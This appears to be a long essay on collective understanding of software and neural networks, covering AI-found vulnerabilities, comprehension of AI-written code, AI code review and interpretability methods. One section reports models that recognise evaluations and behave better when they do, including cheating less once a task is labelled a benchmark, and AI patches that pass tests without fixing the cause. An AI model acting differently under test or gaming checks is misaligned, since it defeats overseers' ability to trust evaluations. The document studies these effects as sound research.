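The first number is not a count of real flaws. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic puts the share that turn out to be real at 94.2 percent, but questions how that figure treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. Maintainers may also be stricter. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities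 and confirmed six others as low-severity flaws.

The number of fixes, by contrast, understates how many flaws have been repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own products without reporting them to Anthropic's list. Still, among the open-source projects, repairs are falling far behind the discovery of possible flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in early September. Two months later there were nearly 12,000 more possible flaws and only 15 more fixes.

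AI can also write repairs, but a 2026 experiment suggests that someone who knows the code still has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. Stronger models have come out since. These two seldom removed the whole problem without changing something else. Some of their repairs passed the tests without addressing the underlying cause, much like the patches in Naur's compiler story.

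### Was shared understanding good enough?

Critics of shared understanding can argue that it missed many flaws. Even if only half of the 37,966 candidates are real, owners, reviewers and tests all missed about 19,000 flaws, and much of this code was mature. One possible explanation is that reviewers miss the same flaws, much as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes. Adding reviewers who find the same things difficult doesn't help much, but a very different kind of reviewer can find many flaws quickly.

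Defenders can reply that the system was good enough. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and many of the problems reported in curl turned out to be harmless. Banks and hospitals relied on this software for years while it contained most of the flaws. When something went wrong, somebody usually fixed it. Within ten days of the CrowdStrike crash, about 99 percent of the affected program's Windows installations were running again.

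The defenders have the better case for most software so far, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The count includes only attacks that someone noticed, and it covers just a few months. The past record also comes from a time when finding such flaws took scarce human skill. Attackers can now use AI too, so past successes are less reliable evidence about the future.

Whether shared understanding is good enough also depends on whether people can patch the system in time. Shared understanding of Linux has mostly been good enough for repair, but it has not ruled out serious flaws. People could place the same limited trust in a neural network for work where they notice its mistakes, can undo the damage and can correct the network before the mistakes recur. That trust would not be enough where a single failure could do permanent damage, because even a fast repair would come too late. Developers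 can withdraw a faulty model or block certain requests within hours, but changing the weights in a way that fully removes the behavior is harder, for the reasons that Barez and colleagues give.

### Tests that a model recognizes

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This weakens tests as evidence because the 3/*p* rule assumes that tests are a fair sample of real use. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them, three million successful tests don't show how it behaves in real use.

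In at least one case, a model appears to have cheated much less when it recognized a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

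Testers can't correct for this by assuming that models always behave better in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test.

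Developers do not always publish how much evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior in tests. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model showed signs of treating the situation as a test, and those signs were connected to a choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

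Conventional software can recognize tests too. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An engineer with the source code could have found the rule that did this. A neural network can behave differently under test without anyone writing such a rule, and researchers can't yet search its weights reliably enough to rule that out. For now, the closest thing to a road test is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but this can measure only behavior that has already occurred.

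## Experiments with programmers on code that no person wrote

Someone at Volkswagen wrote the rule that recognized emissions tests and knew what it was for. Until recently, people could assume that whoever wrote almost any part of a program had known its purpose, even if that person had since left, but nobody has ever understood the parts of a neural network in that way.

Researchers can use code written by AI models to test how much this difference matters. Anyone who knows the programming language can read such code, but nobody may ever have understood it. If programmers can maintain it anyway, a system's parts don't need an author who understood them, as long as people can work them out later.

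### Was there always somebody who knew?

In February 2026 the software engineer Lorin Hochstein addressed this question in *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, on his blog Surfing Complexity. He quotes the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who once heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20 percent of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether anyone did, since a full answer would have to cover call routing, satellites, repair crews and corporate finance. Hochstein expects AI to make the problem worse, but concludes that people's knowledge of complex technology has always been partial.

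Simon Wardley's warning about building things without understanding them had helped prompt the post. He replied in the comments that one person's ignorance was never the problem. An executive who doesn't read code relies on managers and senior developers who can, so "comprehension still remains in the chain", or people can at least hope to recover it. Wardley argues that with AI-written code, developers hand over the comprehension too, so that chain no longer exists.

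Another commenter described such a chain from 1977, when he was on a team building a digital telephone switch. The programmers couldn't capture a century of telephone engineering in their neat design, so the company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day they asked him what should happen next with odd combinations of equipment, and he either knew or looked it up in his binders.

Hochstein is right about individuals, but collective understanding depends on Wardley's point. It does no harm that some programmers don't know something about a system, provided someone else does. A developer can still read code that a model wrote, so whether anyone understands that code is a factual question.

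If Anyone Builds It draws a sharper contrast, using Deep Blue as its example. The site says Deep Blue's builders could predict with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behavior, because they wouldn't have put in a part without knowing what it did. The site gives no source for this, though it is plausible for a chess program built by specialists. That standard is too high for large software. Few of the engineers who worked on the inherited parts of Windows Vista had worked on those parts before, so anyone who once understood them may have been hard to find.

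### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

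The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both programs and four of the 26 people in the other group did not.

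How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants pasted in the code it wrote, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Two others had it write the code and then asked questions about the result. They averaged 24 minutes and 86 percent. The groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so perhaps the higher scores came from better programmers asking better questions.

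### Finding faults in generated code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood particular programs, rather than how well they learned a library. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and produced another with a chat model. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants, who had not been warned, to find them.

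| | Written alone | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

In this experiment, using the AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching. But participants missed 20 percent of the faults in the generated code, compared with 11.5 percent in their own. Some of that difference is due to memory. Participants said they had recognized 59 percent of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the generated code. That advantage would presumably shrink over the years as programmers forget what they wrote.

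The last column is the most relevant to code that nobody understands. A language model had written two of the three unseen programs. People had a description of the task but no author to ask, and they still found two thirds of the faults in about four minutes. However, 13 percent of the places they marked in unseen code were not faults, compared with 2 to 3 percent in the other two conditions.

Participants noticed the difference only some of the time. Of the 33 who rated their understanding before the search, 18 gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had generated. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one of them described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

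Those participants used a chat window, whereas a coding agent edits the program's files itself and leaves the programmer with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent and others with a chatbot that supplied only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users produced more complete games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

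Half of those questions tested whether students could recall what their code contained. The agent's users did worse on these and on questions about what a piece of code was for, but not on questions about how the website would behave if someone changed a snippet. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what a maintainer needs, and to what Naur meant by a theory, than remembering which functions exist. The harm to that ability is therefore less certain than the overall score suggests.

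All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how complete the first version was, these students did worse.

### When somebody else takes over the code

Maintainers usually work on code that other people wrote, so the original author's understanding may matter less. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, studied this with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants, assigned at random, then extended those versions without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of the code they produced.

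This is good evidence that AI help doesn't make code noticeably harder for a newcomer to read, but weaker evidence about code that nobody understood. Borg and colleagues ran the study in late 2024, before coding agents became common, so the first developers may have understood their programs well. The experiment also measured only what newcomers could get from the code, not what they might have learned by talking to someone like George.

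AI can also help people change an existing program without helping them understand it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar application of 3,818 lines, the first without the assistant GitHub Copilot and the second with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but they answered questions about the code no better, even though they had spent longer with it by then. After writing code, the students who understood the application best went back to inspect the code about 4.7 times as often as the others. Studies of ownership treat a maintainer's record of successful changes as a sign of knowledge, but these results suggest that the record is less informative when an AI model makes the changes.

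### Cognitive debt

Programmers say a team has technical debt when it saves time by writing hasty code that it will have to clean up later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey describes a related problem called cognitive debt, which is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. It can grow even while the code is clean and all the tests pass. Storey agrees that nobody has ever needed to understand a whole system, but the members of a team must together understand enough to change it safely. In *Cognitive Tours* (2026), Storey writes that the symptom of too much cognitive debt is that no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do.

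Cognitive debt is another name for the failure of the third condition, lasting knowledge. Use of the term has grown faster than efforts to measure the debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. The paper collects practitioners' accounts of the debt, including complaints of harder debugging and fragmented knowledge. Such accounts show that developers are worried, but they can't show how large the gap is or how fast it grows.

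The experiments with planted faults and quizzes measure individuals within a single session. Storey's definition suggests a better test. Every few months, a company could ask a team to predict the effects of twenty small changes, make the changes in a copy of the system, and count how many predictions were right. A falling score would indicate cognitive debt in Storey's sense, no matter who wrote the code.

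Some evidence suggests that people feel less responsible for generated code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 45 percent of their submitted code their own, compared with 81 percent for students without it. Code ownership at a company is a formal duty that doesn't depend on this feeling, but an owner who regards half the code as somebody else's might put less effort into learning it.

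As a remedy, Storey proposes a tool for making guided tours of a codebase. The tours link users' needs and design decisions to the code and tests. AI can suggest stops on a tour and flag outdated ones, but people choose the stops and write the explanations, because Storey thinks they come to understand the system by doing this work.

### How Anthropic reviews code that Claude wrote

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production code, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*. The share is about 90 percent for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of that codebase. In 2025, Borg and colleagues cited announcements from Microsoft, Meta and Google that AI generated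 roughly a third of their new code.

No one has a complete mental model of Claude Code, but the same is true of Linux. The more worrying possibility is that no one understands some parts of Claude Code, and reading everything is no longer a realistic safeguard. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced.

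*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) says the team now tries to use as little human review as it can without causing more incidents or reverts (changes it has to undo). *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a process in which Claude runs the tests, several agents look for bugs, and other agents vote on which findings are real. A separate security review can block the change. People still review some of the work, and Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says the company wants human experts for security-sensitive code.

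Between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure understanding, since teams revert only the mistakes they notice. The number of reverts may also have risen. If changes had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, there would have been a fifth more reverts.

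The reviewers may also share blind spots, much as the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested shared faults. The developer paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs can't establish a general rate, but they are a reason to use more than one model for review.

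### What a newcomer can recover

Suppose a model writes a renewals module for the library, and the programmer merges it without reading it. A year later Anna's successor opens the file. She finds functions with names such as "days until due", calls to the calendar module that she can follow, and conditions she can test one at a time. She can probably figure out how the module works, much as Goedecke does with abandoned code, but she may not find out why it refuses a third renewal. If that limit came from library policy, the reason may survive in a document or in the original prompt. If the model made it up, she will waste time searching for a reason that never existed.

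Wardley's worry is therefore stronger about the reasons behind code than about how the code works. The experiments support this only for small programs. Participants worked on code ranging from a single function to a few thousand lines, usually for an hour or two, and many were students. Most experiments used models much weaker than today's. Current models might write clearer code, or might leave people with even less to do. No experiment followed a team for years as it maintained millions of lines that no member had ever understood. In a system that large, small gaps in each owner's knowledge could add up.

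Still, if people can learn to maintain code that no person wrote, that weakens the argument that neural networks are impossible to understand because they have no human author. The greater obstacle is that weights come without names, modules or statements that a person can read one by one. Nobody could find four altered weights among billions by reading them, the way someone who knows Java can spot a plus that should be a minus.

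If Anyone Builds It gives an example of how much work it takes to make up for a network's lack of labels. A small language model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce had already collected statistics on what made each position in the network active, and had trained another AI to summarize them in English. The summaries linked some of the most active positions to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, in all of which 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. According to the site, fixing such a mistake in a five-line Python program would have been trivial. The researchers first had to produce the kind of labels that a programmer can read in the text of even badly written code.

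## Experiments on whether networks divide into understandable parts

The labels that Transluce's researchers produced were like variable names in a program. Olah wrote in 2022 that finding such meanings is arguably the central task in interpreting a network. The statement *y = x + 5* means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for. Someone who has only a compiled program must first work out how the computer's memory divides into variables, and then what each variable holds. Olah thinks modules are less important. He says a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". On this view, understandable features, which are a network's nearest equivalent to variables, make it possible to interpret a network, and modules may make it easier.

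Sharing the work among teams also seems to require modules. Suppose somebody rewrote the library program as a single function with 1,000 well-named variables. Anna could explain what "days late" means, and a colleague could explain "holiday". But before changing how the program calculates "days late", Anna would have to read every line that might use it, and her colleague would have to do the same for "holiday", so they couldn't divide the checking between them. Olah's claim is about whether anybody can make sense of a system, whereas modules like Parnas's let people ignore each other's parts. For collective understanding, a network would need features, and those features would have to form groups that people can study separately.

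Olah suggests that features might provide "the ultimate kind of modularity". If every feature has a clear meaning, each weight connects two features that people understand, so they could share out the reading one weight at a time. But a feature's activity depends on all the weights leading into it, so someone who had read only one of them couldn't guarantee much about what the network will do.

### How overlapping features blur the boundaries

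Superposition makes it hard for a team even to measure its own features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its features point in random directions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. To find out how strongly feature 1 is present, a researcher measures the activations *h* along its direction:

φ₁ · *h* = α₁ + α₂(φ₁ · φ₂) + α₃(φ₁ · φ₃) + …

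The first term is the answer the researcher wants, and the rest are errors from other features. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, each adds or subtracts about 0.032. These errors partly cancel, and their typical total is √50 × 0.032, or about 0.22.

An absent feature will then have a reading above 0.5 about 1.3 percent of the time. If the network has 100,000 features, about 1,300 absent ones will seem at least half present, far more than the 50 or so that really are. No single other feature causes much of this noise, so a team that owned twenty features would have to know which of everyone else's features were active before it could read its own accurately.

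Real features don't point in random directions. Training may reduce the noise by pushing apart features that often occur together, but related features may also point in similar directions, which would increase it.

### Early searches for modules

In 2021 Daniel Filan and several colleagues looked for modules among the neurons themselves. They treated networks as graphs, with neurons as points and weights as links of different strengths, and searched for groups with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest. Simon described nearly decomposable systems in much the same way. Trained networks usually divided into such groups better than untrained ones, and often better than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training therefore seems to produce some grouping, but a group of strongly linked neurons may not do anything that a person could name.

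Róbert Csordás and colleagues started instead from the functions a network could perform and searched for the weights each one needed. They found that common types of network tend not to reuse weights when a task calls for the same operation in different places. Similarly, if the library program had separate calendars for loans and notices, anyone who corrected one would also have to find the other. Neither group studied large language models.

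### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Much of the later work has looked for features, mostly with sparse autoencoders. The first half of an autoencoder turns a layer's activations *h* into a long list *z* of feature strengths, and the second half rebuilds the activations from that list:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*),  *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and a common version called TopK keeps only the *k* largest. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the rebuilt activations *ĥ* as close as possible to the originals. For the small language model GPT-2, an autoencoder might describe the 768 activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) with 64 active features from a dictionary of 16,384.

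Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this score can be badly misleading. They studied ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variation lay along a single direction, because of a few enormous values that depend little on the text. An autoencoder can score well just by reproducing that direction. If it does so almost perfectly, then

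unexplained share of all variation ≈ (1 − *w*) × unexplained share outside the main direction,

where *w* is the main direction's share of the variation. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − *w* is only about 1/890. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of all its variation but left 33 percent of the variation outside the main direction unexplained.

The autoencoders left between 12 and 33 percent of this remaining variation unexplained, depending on the model. Delisle and Tan improved them by removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the unexplained share by about a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, to 22 percent, but by less than 5 percent for the other models they tested.

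The unexplained part includes information that the model uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10 percent of its training. Models improve slowly late in training, so this figure makes a modest loss of accuracy look dramatic. Still, a team that owned all 16 million features would lack some of what GPT-4 uses in that layer.

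### Do two runs find the same parts?

Teams can't own features until they agree on what the features are. One check is to train two autoencoders on the same activations, changing only their random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back.

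The two runs shared 42 percent of their features for the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30 percent for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Larger dictionaries had a smaller percentage of features in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the features that didn't recur were still easy to understand. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. A team that had only the second autoencoder might never learn that there was a legal-citation feature to look after.

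Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52 percent of the features appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent appeared in 5 percent or fewer. Removing some of the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as capital letters or word fragments. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8 percent were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

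The agreement is higher partly because the test was easier. Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared features only by the direction that writes them back.

Delisle and Tan found that runs agreed much less on the features that seem most important. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened a model's predictions. In five of the ten models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features, on average, had no match in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match. The main direction was again responsible, because each autoencoder had built it from a different set of features whose other effects canceled out. Removing one of these features meant the other effects no longer canceled, which made predictions much worse.

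Such features make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary, so this result may be compatible with the finding that stable features account for most of what a dictionary does. Delisle and Tan also found a remedy for these features: when they removed the main direction first, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 recurred. The general problem remains, however, because agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

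Two autoencoders can reproduce a model's activations about equally well but have few closely matching features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from the model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its features closely matched features of the latter. For an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

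Convincing descriptions of features don't show that a network divides into understandable parts, either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic methods still produced descriptions that scored well, although far fewer of the features recurred from run to run than with the trained model.

### Sharing out the features

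A company could avoid these disagreements by having everyone use the same dictionary. Software teams also work with one division of a program, which doesn't have to be the only correct one. A shared dictionary would let a researcher tell a colleague that feature 4,017 had changed and be understood.

Problems would arise when the developers trained the model further and researchers had to make a new dictionary. If a third or more of a dictionary's features can differ purely by chance, the owner of a feature that has disappeared can't easily tell whether the model has changed or only the dictionary. The third condition, lasting knowledge, therefore depends on stable features even if everyone uses the same names.

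Researchers can make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the first half of the autoencoder with a slower calculation that searches for the best feature strengths for each input. On artificial data, this method recovered the known features almost perfectly, even where standard autoencoders failed badly. On four real models, the average similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.84, compared with roughly 0.71 for six standard methods, though the best of those six came within 2 percent of the new method. All four models were small, and Choi and colleagues don't claim the improvement would carry over to models with billions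 of parameters.

Agreement between runs also doesn't determine how finely to divide the network. In the image model CLIP, a standard autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles, while the new method had five similar features, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A company could assign all five to one owner, as it might with five short functions in one file, but only after someone notices that they belong together.

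Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, which each autoencoder divides differently. Teams could perhaps own regions like this one instead of single features, but the team that owned this one would constantly be working in space that also belonged to the owners of stable features. By one measure, the region takes up about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions and the stable features take up about 80 percent, so the two regions overlap.

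### Dividing the weights instead

Features describe the information in a layer, but not how the weights turn it into the next layer's activations. In 2025 researchers began trying to divide the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two of the first methods. Both look for components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any one input. The second method is more practical because it uses simpler components and learns to predict which ones are needed.

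Those simpler pieces split each weight matrix into a sum:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly its input points along one direction, *v*, and outputs a proportional amount along another direction, *u*. However, many different sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix. For example, a matrix that passes on two numbers, *x* and *y*, unchanged could be split into one piece that copies *x* and another that copies *y*. It could also be split into one piece that puts the average of *x* and *y* in both places and another that restores the difference between them.

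Bushnaq and colleagues choose among the possibilities by requiring each input to need as few pieces as possible and the other pieces to be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. If two pieces cancel each other out, both count as needed, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not. During training, a search program repeatedly looks for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

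Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations, which hold more than half of the parameters. The method split the rest into about 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many pieces had a clear role. One responds mainly to forms of the verb "to be", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The number of pieces also seems to depend more on the network than on the method. When they varied the available space from half to four times the usual amount, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time, counted slightly differently from the 10,000 above.

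The pieces often cross the boundaries that designers build into a network. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from, and researchers have often studied them one at a time, as if they were modules. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, none of the pieces that control which tokens the heads attend to belonged to just one head. One pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Assigning each head to a different person would have split that mechanism among several people.

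One reason for caution is that when the model keeps only the pieces the method marks as needed, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training. More seriously for the second condition, a longer search found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal completely changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how well a good decomposition should withstand such removals. For now, an owner who learns that her piece is idle on some input can't be sure it would stay harmless if other owners changed theirs.

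Separate runs also find somewhat different parts. The average similarity between the best-matched directions was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for one standard kind of transcoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a layer does). Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of parts. That would be acceptable for a company that picked one decomposition and kept using it, but independent teams would find it harder to confirm each other's results.

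To test repair, the same researchers edited one piece by hand to change which emoticons the model produced. They had picked emoticons because few pieces seemed to deal with them. Ordinary retraining worked better than the hand edit.

Applying the method to larger models has meant narrowing its scope. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by recovering only the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. This could help someone trace a known fault, but it can't rule out different behavior on other inputs.

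In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, by tying each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations. To test how coherent the pieces were, they showed a language model four examples that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For pieces of Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62 percent of the time with their method and 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. However, this comparison covered only one weight matrix in each model, and Qwen-3-8B has about 250. Cao and colleagues also decomposed matrices in several layers to recover a well-studied circuit, but that circuit is only one mechanism. They dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination,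 because it gave mixed or negative results. Their pieces may be easier to name, but there is weaker evidence that people can treat them separately.

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

Researchers can train a network to have simpler connections from the start, instead of dividing an ordinary network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

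The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, fixing every other component at its average value. Among models of equal general ability, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in the ordinary ones.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit uses 12 components and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. This circuit alone did the task almost perfectly, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed it from the full model.

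That circuit is probably the closest thing to a well-understood module in any of these experiments, but its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Someone responsible for the circuit would still have to find out what the other 32 do.

Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a second circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A librarian might want this kind of prediction from Anna, and it came from understanding a mechanism rather than trying many inputs.

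The researchers chose these three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, so the examples were favorable. Each took about a day to study, and the researchers only partly understood the third, which tracks what type of value a variable holds.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse network's nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. This supports Olah's idea that each weight could simply connect two meaningful features, at least in networks trained to be sparse.

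Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they conclude that nobody will be able to use the method to build or fully interpret the most advanced models.

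They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second example worked less well. A company might one day use such a translation to study a narrow but important behavior, such as deception, without explaining the whole model.

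### How far the methods reach in large models

Sparse autoencoders have gone furthest. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides them for every layer of seven Qwen models. The largest are a model with 27 billion parameters and one with 30 billion that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The other approaches cover much less:

| Approach | Largest model | What researchers divided |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders for every layer | About 30 billion parameters | Activations, one layer at a time |
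| Comparing autoencoders between runs | 70 billion parameters | Activations of one layer |
| Decomposing the weights of every layer | 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the layers | All weight matrices except those that convert tokens to and from activations |
| Decomposing a few weight matrices | About 8 billion parameters | One matrix in the main comparison |
| Training with sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple Python tasks |

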